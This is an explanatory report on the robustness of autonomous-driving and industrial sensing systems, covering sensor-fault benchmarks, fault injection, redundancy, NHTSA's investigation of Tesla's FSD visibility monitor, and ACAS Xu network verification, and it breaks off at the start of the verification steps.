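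Some evidence supports synthetic tests. Pezzementi and colleagues could in some cases predict a detector's robustness to depth-dependent haze and defocus from tests that used no depth information. Simple filters may therefore be good enough for some comparisons, although the more realistic images in that study were also synthetic. Li and colleagues found pictures on the web that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but these did not come from a car's camera in bad weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that because their corruptions are so varied, better scores should indicate better robustness in general, which is plausible but needs checking against real conditions.

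The most direct check would be to rank the same detectors in simulated fog and in real fog of known density, and see whether the rankings agree. Until a developer has done this for the camera and detector in question, a failure on synthetic images is more informative than a pass, which may only mean that the simulation left out whatever causes failures on the road. A failure takes little effort to find and gives the developer a reason to collect real images of that condition.

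Even perfect simulation would cover only the conditions somebody thought to simulate. Koopman illustrates this with two imaginary fleets, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and engineers could fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million to only 1.01 million miles.

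## Missing, frozen and drifting sensor data

Fog and blur degrade an image but leave some of the scene visible. When a camera, cable or data link fails, the model may receive nothing from that sensor, or data that no longer match the scene.

Conventional software can be written to stop with an error message when an input is missing. A neural network has no such reaction of its own. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers fill its input, and the last step of a typical classifier turns the result into probabilities that sum to one. Because the network expects an input of fixed size, the surrounding software also has to put something in place of missing data, often zeros or the last valid reading. The output then looks normal for each of the common faults:

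| Fault | What the model receives | Why the output looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing channel | Zeros or another filler | A black image resembles night, and zero is often the average value of a rescaled sensor reading |
| Frozen frame | The same old image again and again | Every pixel came from a real scene |
| Stuck value | One repeated number | The number is within the usual range and suggests a steady process |
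| Offset | The true value plus a constant | The signal keeps its usual shape and noise |
| Drift | An error that grows slowly | Each reading is close to the one before |
| Delay | Correct data that arrive late | The data were true when the sensor measured them |
| Wrong timestamp | Correct data labelled with the wrong time | Each reading is realistic, but the model combines different moments |

Small timing faults can cause large errors in position and speed. If an image is delayed by 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 6 metres from where the image implies. An object that moves 1 metre between two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart is travelling at 10 metres per second, but if a timestamp error doubles the recorded interval, the calculated speed is only 5 metres per second.

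### Lost cameras and lost frames in driving detectors

Many driving detectors combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the surroundings seen from above. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested how well such detectors work when images are bad or missing. They altered the validation images of nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras around the car.

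In the "camera crash" condition, the same cameras stay dark over time. In "frame lost", each camera drops out independently with the same probability at every time step, so a missing view may return a moment later. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the extended study, gives three severity levels for each condition. A crash removes two, four or five of the six cameras, and the probability of losing a frame is 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. Both conditions remove the same share of images on average, about 61 per cent over the three levels.

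The main measure is the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The other half depends on errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects the detector found.

The table shows some of the 22 camera-only detectors in the main comparison. Each detector's score under a fault is an average over the three levels, calculated from the published percentages of its clean score that it kept.

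| Detector | Use of earlier frames | Clean score | Camera crash | Frame lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | None | 0.422 | 0.286 (68%) | 0.260 (62%) |
| PETR, larger version | None | 0.455 | 0.292 (64%) | 0.279 (61%) |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 version | None | 0.377 | 0.249 (66%) | 0.192 (51%) |
| Sparse4D | Yes | 0.544 | 0.287 (53%) | 0.261 (48%) |
| BEVFormer, base version | Yes | 0.517 | 0.315 (61%) | 0.302 (58%) |
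| SOLOFusion, short history | Yes | 0.391 | 0.254 (65%) | 0.219 (56%) |
| SOLOFusion, long history | Yes | 0.485 | 0.316 (65%) | 0.249 (51%) |
| SOLOFusion, both | Yes | 0.538 | 0.381 (71%) | 0.346 (64%) |

A higher score on clean images did not guarantee a higher score with cameras missing. Sparse4D beat DETR3D by 0.12 on clean images, but the two scored almost the same in both fault conditions.

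Earlier frames can in principle fill a gap, because an object that was visible a moment ago is probably still nearby. The combined version of SOLOFusion, which uses 16 frames, had the best scores in the table under both faults. But the long-history version lost a larger share of its score than the short-history version when frames were missing, so a longer history alone is not enough. In a separate check on BEVFormer, Xie and colleagues found that errors in the detector's internal features built up over successive bad frames but stayed smaller than when the detector used no history.

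These percentages probably understate the danger. When a failed camera causes the detector to miss a car, the detector makes no position or speed error on that car, so the miss directly lowers only half of the score. Losses are larger on other tasks. The score of a model that marks vehicles on a map fell from 0.348 to 0.200 when cameras failed and to 0.170 when frames were lost, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true positions.

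Adding a second kind of sensor helps only if the model has learned to work without the first. BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, had an overall detection score of 0.714 with both and 0.680 when the researchers set every camera pixel to zero. Removing all the lidar data reduced the fusion models' scores to zero, so the researchers kept the lidar points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car. Even then, BEVFusion's mean average precision fell from 0.685 to 0.079, while the same design trained on cameras alone reached 0.356. The cameras still supplied useful information, but the combined model depended on lidar and could not use that information. Its overall detection score fell less sharply, to 0.334, and so understates how many objects the model missed.

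Neither camera condition includes a frozen frame. Good results with lost frames are weak evidence that a detector can handle frozen ones, because a black image removes one view, while an old image may lead the detector to place cars where they no longer are.

### Drift and missing channels in industrial forecasts

Factories and power networks have similar problems with much simpler signals, such as temperatures, flows and loads. In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) trained over 10,000 models of nine designs to predict the next 30 readings from the previous 90. They used six datasets, including one from a small-scale water treatment plant. They then disturbed a tenth of the sensors with ten types of fault, gradually increasing the severity. They modelled "drift" as a constant offset over the whole input, which is a reasonable approximation when a sensor's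 error barely changes over those 90 readings.

For each fault, they divided the model's error on clean data by its error with the fault and averaged this ratio over all severities. They then multiplied these averages to get a robustness score, where 1 means the faults had no effect on average.

DLinear, a simple linear model, had the lowest average error on clean test data (0.259) but also the lowest robustness score (0.275). LSTM, a recurrent network that processes readings one after another, had a clean error of 0.502 and the highest robustness score (0.641). Missing data did the most harm overall, and the recurrent models handled it better than most. The researchers suggest this is because recurrent models give more weight to recent readings, so damage to earlier ones matters less.

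LSTM is not necessarily the better choice during a fault, because a model can score well on error ratios and still be inaccurate. If ten faults contribute equally to DLinear's score, each multiplies its error by about 1.14, giving an error of roughly 0.29. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for LSTM. These estimates are rough because they mix averages from different datasets and do not show the effect of the worst fault. The scores also varied so much between datasets that the ranking may not hold for a particular plant.

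A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), avoids this ambiguity by reporting the error on clean data, the error under the worst fault and the ratio between them. It applies eight faults to data from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway sensors. At full severity, most faults affect half of the eligible channels. A stuck sensor can stay frozen for the whole input, and a gap in the data can cover half of it.

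On the motorway data, PatchTST had the lowest clean error, but its worst fault caused larger errors than ModernTCN's did. The most harmful type of fault depended on the task. It was usually noise when a model predicted a single quantity, and frozen or missing data when it predicted every channel. In another test, on the transformer data, predicting only the oil temperature instead of all seven channels changed the worst type of fault for all seven designs at the longer forecast length. This makes sense because a model that must predict a dead channel has lost its most direct evidence about that channel.

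### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see how a system reacts. A test of a car in simulation might go as follows:

1. Choose a fault model, such as a front camera that repeats its last frame.
2. Choose where to inject it (in the sensor data, between two software modules or in the final command), when it starts and how long it lasts.
3. Run the system without the fault and record its behaviour. Engineers call this the golden run.
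4. Repeat the same journey with the fault.
5. Compare the runs, first the model's output, then the commands to the brakes and steering, and finally the distance to other road users.

The last comparison matters because a detector might miss a car for one frame and find it again in the next, before the brakes would have reacted.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) applied this method to two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They simulated each journey 50 times without injecting faults, because even fault-free runs differ slightly. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of an object in its path or moved more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

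The researchers flipped bits at random in the graphics processor's calculations in 2,400 runs of DriveAV, and no run was hazardous. About 1.9 per cent of these faults changed a driving command and 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang. New sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second, so most wrong results were soon replaced. Some faults that lasted for many frames did cause hazards. In one Apollo run, a false throttle command lasted for 30 frames, about four seconds, and left the car too little time to stop.

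To find single faults that cause a hazard, the researchers listed 41 types of fault that could occur in each of 2,400 frames, or 98,400 possibilities per journey. At nine minutes each, simulating them all would take 615 days. They instead trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable affects others, on runs with and without faults. For every frame of the golden run, it estimated how a fault would change the car's safety margin, defined as

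safety margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

The search kept faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or less. In under four hours, it selected 561 faults from three urban journeys, and simulation confirmed that 460 of them, or 82 per cent, caused a hazard. These 460 were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the system first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake.

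Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, but this compares four hours of searching with exhaustively simulating only one journey. If we count all three journeys and add the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults, the speed-up is about 760 times, which is still very useful.

They also report that 5,000 random experiments found no hazard. At least 460 of the 295,200 possibilities were hazardous, so the experiments should have found about eight if they had drawn from the same list of faults. Many of them used other faults, such as the flipped bits, so the contrast is weaker evidence about the search method than it seems.

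The injected faults changed calculations and the outputs of software modules, such as an obstacle's class, not the raw camera images. The study therefore shows which wrong outputs are dangerous, but not how often a broken camera would produce them. It also gives a reason to take persistent sensor faults seriously, because the next frame can correct a brief error, but a frozen camera provides no new image.

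### Checks that can detect a fault

The simplest response is to check the data before the model uses them. A range check rejects impossible values, and a rate check rejects impossible changes. For a car's speed sensor, the limits might be 0 to 90 metres per second and a change of at most 1.5 metres per second in a tenth of a second. These checks catch a broken wire that sends the reading to its maximum value, but they miss slow drift. A sensor that drifts by 0.01 metres per second every second passes both checks, even though its error reaches 6 metres per second after ten minutes.

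A freshness check compares a reading's timestamp with the current time, or checks that a counter has increased with each message. It detects a link that has stopped sending, but can miss a frozen camera if the software resends an old image with a new timestamp. Comparing the pixels of successive frames can reveal this, because random noise makes two raw frames from a working sensor almost certain to differ. None of these checks detects glare that blinds a camera, so a separate monitor is needed to estimate visibility.

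Detecting slow drift requires comparing data over a longer period. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking how the distribution of each input changes between time periods. A change may come from the process rather than the sensor, so somebody still has to find the cause. The paper also recommends reporting how the model's error grows as simulated faults become more severe, instead of a single pass or fail.

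A check that finds a fault should set a validity flag, a separate value that marks the channel as usable or not. The flag lets the model distinguish a zero that means "average temperature" from one that means "no data". The training data must include flagged gaps, or the model will not learn what the flag means. The flag is only as reliable as the check that sets it, and a frozen image marked as valid may do more harm than one with no flag.

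A different sensor can reveal errors that look plausible in a single signal. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, compare the distance measured by a depth camera with the distance from lidar. If the two nearly agree, the system leaves the camera's value alone. As the disagreement grows between a lower and an upper threshold, a weight w rises from 0 to 1, and the system calculates

output = (1 − w) × camera distance + w × repaired distance

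The repaired distance is the camera's value plus a correction that a small network learns partly from a forecast based on recent readings. Suppose the camera gives 3.0 metres, the true distance is 2.0 metres and the repaired value is 2.2 metres. If the disagreement is halfway between the thresholds and w is 0.5, the output is 2.6 metres. This is more accurate than the camera's value but still 0.6 metres too far.

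In tests with strongly corrupted distance signals, the typical error was 0.32 metres, about 35 per cent lower than the best competing forecasting model's. The data came from a small test car driven indoors at up to 2 metres per second, so the result may not hold on a motorway. The method also treats lidar as the reference, so a lidar error can cause it to "repair" a correct camera reading. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, it makes no repair. Without lidar data, the system constantly applies the full correction. An attacker can also imitate a fault, for instance by making a stop sign undetectable for a second.

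### Training for gaps and reconstructing signals

Another response is to remove inputs at random during training so that the model learns to manage without them. The evidence for this is mixed. Xie and colleagues trained five camera detectors on all eight of their image corruptions, including missing cameras. Scores in snow rose by between 0.06 and 0.20, but scores with crashed cameras or lost frames changed by between −0.02 and +0.01, and half of those ten changes were decreases. A network can learn to recognise the traces of an object that remain visible in snow, but it has nothing to work from when an image is missing unless another camera or an earlier frame shows the same place.

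Learning to reconstruct hidden images worked better. PETR first trained this way, with a method called M-BEV, improved its score from 0.235 to 0.276 when cameras crashed and from 0.234 to 0.272 when frames were lost. These gains of about 17 per cent were larger than its gains for blur or reduced colour. Ordinary pre-training, which started BEVDet from a network already trained on a related detection task, helped with blur and darkness but not with missing cameras.

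Results for industrial forecasts are just as uneven. Windmann and colleagues trained models on seven types of fault related to, but different from, the eight in their 2026 test. This consistently reduced the effect of faults on the motorway data, but on the air-quality and wind-turbine data it helped or harmed depending on the random seed used in training. Adversarial training helped on those two datasets but made the motorway models more sensitive to faults. No method helped on every dataset, so a developer has to test a method on the faults that the particular plant or vehicle is likely to have.

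*Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) argues that such benchmarks measure fragility without repairing it, and looks for a change in the model's architecture that restores the lost accuracy. However, any reconstruction can estimate a lost value only from other sensors and past readings. It may continue the path of a car that was already visible, but it cannot recover a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera failed and whom no other sensor detected. The system should therefore flag the value as estimated and increase its uncertainty over time, so that the vehicle can slow down before the estimate becomes useless.

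### Redundancy and common causes

A second channel, such as a spare camera with its own processor, protects against a failure of the first only if the two do not fail together. Suppose each channel fails with probability p = 0.001 during a journey. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, a software bug or low sun in front of two cameras that face the same way. Engineers call this share β. The probability becomes

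βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand

The common causes make a double failure about 100 times more likely, and they account for over 99 per cent of double failures. A third identical channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. Reducing β is more effective, for example by using separate power supplies or adding radar, which does not depend on light. Two neural networks trained on the same images may also share a cause of failure, because both can fail on a scene missing from the training data.

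The calculation assumes that the system detects when the first channel fails and switches to the second. If the checks miss 5 per cent of the first channel's failures, the missed failures add about 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the probability that the vehicle acts on bad data, even when the second channel works perfectly. With only two channels, a disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong. The system needs a third source, a check that identifies the faulty channel, or a safe response that depends on neither channel.

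## The US investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Checks for a frozen or disconnected sensor do not detect glare, so software has to determine from the images whether a camera's view is still clear enough. Since 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating whether Tesla's software does this in time to warn the driver.

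The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla used to combine cameras with radar. When it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system. This input monitor is meant to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust has made the camera images unreliable. Without an alert, a driver who can see the road well enough has no reason to suspect a problem with the images.

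### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes that Tesla had reported under a standing federal order. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The alleged problem was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

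On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. The allegation had also narrowed to the claim that the degradation detection system fails to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately.

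By then NHTSA had counted nine incidents. Press reports differ on how many people were hurt. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports one fatal crash and two injury crashes, while Electrek reports one death and one injury. The table in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists one person killed, one person injured and two "injury incidents". These figures are consistent if the second injury incident is the fatal crash, although NHTSA counted the fatal crash separately in 2024.

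The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Even a complete count would not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures will not show how much of the driving was in poor visibility.

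### Missed conditions, late alerts and lost vehicles

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. These are failures of the driving software, not the monitor, but an alert should allow the driver to correct them.

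NHTSA's observations are about particular crashes. The agency has not established that the cars have a safety defect, or that radar or a better alert would have prevented the crashes. It writes that the available data "raise concerns". In its later letter to Tesla, it refers to a "potential failure" and says the drivers may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded FSD's capability.

A smaller case gives clearer evidence that a camera monitor can miss an obvious blockage. It concerned a feature that lets owners call their car across a car park with a phone app. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the front cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. The users did not stop the cars either, although both could see the obstructed camera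 view in the app. Tesla then updated the software to miss fewer blockages, and NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor.

Tesla began developing an update to FSD's monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time, though an earlier alert might still have come too late to prevent them. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

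### The questions of July 2026 and Tesla's answers

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only system, and wants the related emails, test records and technical reports.

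The document is not public. Electrek guesses from its three-word title alone that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations cameras miss. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one specific technical scenario.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In another request, the agency lists 15 public claims, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

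Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No public version of Tesla's answers to those eight requests seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Tesla's own account of the incidents may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its data on eight incidents, saying the data would reveal how its software works and how it investigates crashes. Land Line reported in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that nearly all of the 55 documents then in the agency's online file were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. Outsiders therefore know Tesla's position mostly through NHTSA's summaries.

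The investigation appears to have remained open at the end of 2026, with no recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as ongoing after a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. The release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in bad weather and less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles. The looser monitoring could slow drivers' reactions to alerts.

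### Misses, false alarms and warning time

An input monitor can miss degraded camera images, which leaves the driver relying on software without usable input, or raise a false alarm, which interrupts the driver for no reason. As with the person detectors, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of misses and false alarms, the threshold, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

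Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a visibility monitor because poor visibility is rare. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, about 28 hours, and visibility is poor in 100 of them. The monitor detects 90 of the 100 and gives false alarms in 198 (2 per cent) of the other 9,900. It is 97.9 per cent accurate, while a monitor that never gives an alert would be 99 per cent accurate. Fewer than a third of the tested monitor's alerts are correct, and the driver gets about seven false ones an hour.

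From 2021, many Tesla owners complained of another kind of false alarm, "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records reports about 25,900 vehicles but no collisions, and the agency closed that investigation in June 2026, citing a low hazard to drivers. A false alert from the monitor is less dangerous still, but drivers learn to ignore the monitor if false alerts are frequent. Making the alert less intrusive also has a drawback, as Playtech notes, because drivers may then overlook a real one.

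A correct alert must also come early enough for the driver to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 45 metres before braking, making the total 109 metres. The next table shows the result for a stationary obstacle.

| Alert before impact at constant speed | Distance to obstacle at the alert | Speed at impact |
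|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 30 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 26 m/s |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 16 m/s |
| 3.7 seconds | 111 m | The car stops just in time |

If the alert comes one second before impact, the car hits the obstacle before the driver has touched the brake. A vehicle ahead moving steadily at 20 m/s allows more time, but the driver still needs an alert about 2.2 seconds before impact. A distracted driver would need more warning in both cases.

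The alert therefore has to respond to the fog or glare itself, before the car gets close to anything hidden in it. If visibility is 50 metres, a car with the same brakes and driver can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 18 m/s (65 km/h) or less. The monitor would need to slow the car as well as alert the driver.

In its letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. The agency also counts any crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the preceding 15 seconds. Otherwise, a system that handed over control one second before impact would seem to have had no part in the crash.

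### A camera monitor that estimates type and severity

Tesla's monitor is confidential, but published research shows how one can work. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes a small neural network that examines one camera image at a time. It estimates which of 12 types of degradation are present, including fog, rain, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens, and rates the severity s of each from 0 to 1. It also marks the unreliable parts of the image. The severities are combined into a health score:

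H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

The exponent k is larger for degradations that Aher considers more dangerous. It is 1.84 for a blocked lens, 1.65 for glare, 1.30 for fog and 0.76 for image compression. Fog of severity 0.3 on its own gives a score of 0.7^1.30, or 0.63. Because the terms are multiplied, one severe problem can bring the score close to zero, whereas an average over 12 types would fall only slightly. Aher calls a score of 0.9 or more healthy and one below 0.6 critical, and says that each vehicle needs its own thresholds.

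Real driving images rarely come with severity labels, so Aher trained the network on images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, with synthetic degradations added. The estimated health score differed from the score calculated from the true severities by 0.064 on average. To test whether the score gave early warning, Aher increased each degradation in steps of 0.1 and compared the point at which the score fell below 0.8 with the point at which an object detector, YOLOv8, lost 20 per cent of its performance on clean images.

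The detector reached that point for seven of the 12 types, and the monitor gave an alert first every time. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale, with 0.70 for snow, 0.50 for fog and 0.10 for motion blur. The detector's own confidence, which would be the simplest alarm to use, gave no early warning, and neither did three general measures of image quality. A measure, computed with another network, of how unusual the image was gave a lead of 0.19.

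The time a driver gains from a given lead in severity depends on how fast conditions worsen. If fog severity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a minute, a lead of 0.5 gives the driver 30 seconds. If a car leaves a tunnel and glare rises from 0 to 1 in one second, the same lead gives half a second.

A monitor can also get a long lead by reacting to everything. Aher's monitor gave an alert even for the five types, including glare, that never brought the detector to the failure point. For compression, the lead was 0.90, so the alert must have come at a severity of 0.1 or less. The formula gives at least 0.92 at that severity, which is healthy on Aher's own scale. Aher prefers such caution to missed faults, but acknowledges that too many false warnings would erode drivers' trust.

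A patch of glare that hides only the car ahead may barely change the detector's average performance, so the glare result does not mean that the detector is safe in glare.

Aher also tested the monitor on DAWN, a collection of real images taken in bad weather, without further training. It recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 84.2 per cent. This is good evidence that training on synthetic images carries over to real weather. But recognising fog is easier than predicting when a detector will fail in it, and the test contained no real glare. The 12 types also do not include airborne dust, the third condition in NHTSA's investigation. Aher says a rigorous test would measure visibility, lens dirt, light and detection performance together on real drives.

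### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

A monitor can detect that the cameras are blinded, but it can't supply the missing information. Radar can still measure the distance and relative speed of a vehicle ahead in conditions that degrade a camera image. FSD lacked these measurements when it lost track of the lead vehicle. A radar echo with no matching object in the image would also be a sign that the cameras had missed something.

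Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that radar makes the car less safe. In private messages that Electrek published, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". Ordinary radar signals reflect strongly off metal bridges and signs, which makes these hard to distinguish from a stopped car. If the software relies on radar when the camera shows a clear road, it may brake for a bridge, but if it always relies on the camera when the two disagree, the radar adds nothing. Supporters of camera-only driving also argue that people drive by sight. Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that it did exist and is now common.

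A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose the typical error in estimating distance in clear air is 1 metre for the camera and 4 metres for the radar, and the errors are independent. Averaging the two estimates equally gives an error of about 2.1 metres, twice that of the camera alone, which is Musk's point. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives 0.97 metres, which is negligibly better than the camera alone. If fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres, recalculating the weights gives a combined error of 3.7 metres, but keeping the clear-air weights gives 9.4 metres, so the radar hardly helps.

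An extra sensor therefore improves the estimate as long as the software accurately tracks how reliable each sensor is at that moment. A car with radar must still detect that fog has degraded its camera before it can rely more on the radar. Real conflicts between sensors are harder to resolve than this example, because a false radar echo is not a small random error.

Tesla's other answer is to improve the cameras. In April 2025, it said "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed image. This could recover detail that processing throws away, but not detail lost where light has saturated the sensor or dust hides the object. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

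The phantom braking investigation offers some evidence against Musk's claim. If radar had been the main source of false braking, removing it should have reduced the problem. NHTSA instead found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the move to cameras alone. The agency did not say that the move caused this behaviour, and complaints also rose with publicity. Complaints fell to 19 in 2025, which suggests that a camera-only system can avoid most false braking once its software improves.

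The nine crashes can't settle the dispute either, because there is no comparison with similar cars that had radar. The most useful figures would be crash rates in glare, fog and dust for the same model with and without radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons of how different configurations performed.

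## Proofs for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network

Crash reports and road tests can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. For a small neural network with few inputs, engineers can sometimes prove that no input within stated limits causes a particular error. Researchers have often developed these proof methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues a new advisory every second. The five horizontal advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees.

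### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

The system normally chooses its advisory by looking up a table that gives a score for each advisory in each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table covers 120 million situations and contains 600 million scores. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers shrank it by a factor of 180. Older avionics would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

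A neural network can approximate the table because similar situations usually have similar scores. The researchers' first network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Only one of these networks runs for any given situation, which made them slightly faster than the table. Each has five inputs:

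- the distance to the intruder;
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading;
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own;
- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed.

The outputs are five scores, one for each advisory. In the networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified in *Reluplex* (2017), the best advisory has the lowest score.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks led to about 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. The difference in collisions is too small to show that the networks are safer, but compression evidently did little harm on average. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that such simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

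The networks seem to have remained a research prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as several gigabytes of tables, and proposes compressing them into graphs of yes-or-no tests rather than networks.

### A box of possible inputs

Suppose the sensors measure the intruder's distance as 10,000 feet, with an error of up to 200 feet, and its angle as 0.50 radians, with an error of up to 0.02 radians. The true distance is then between 9,800 and 10,200 feet and the true angle between 0.48 and 0.52 radians. On a graph of distance against angle, the possible values fill a rectangle. With the ranges for the heading and the two speeds included, they fill a five-dimensional box, which is the perturbation set for this measurement.

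Testing individual points in the box proves nothing about the points between them. If the network fails only in a region that spans 1 per cent of the box's width in each of the five dimensions, that region fills 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth, of the box. A million random tests would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

Choosing the size of the box is also difficult, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If the box extends three standard deviations either side of each measured value, and the five errors are independent, the true state lies outside it 1.3 per cent of the time, or about once every 75 seconds at one measurement per second. A larger box contains the true state more often, but the property is then harder to prove and may no longer be true.

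### How a verifier checks every point

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for the whole box. The ACAS Xu networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged (it is "on") and turns a negative number into zero (it is "off"), so relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. Verification has four steps:

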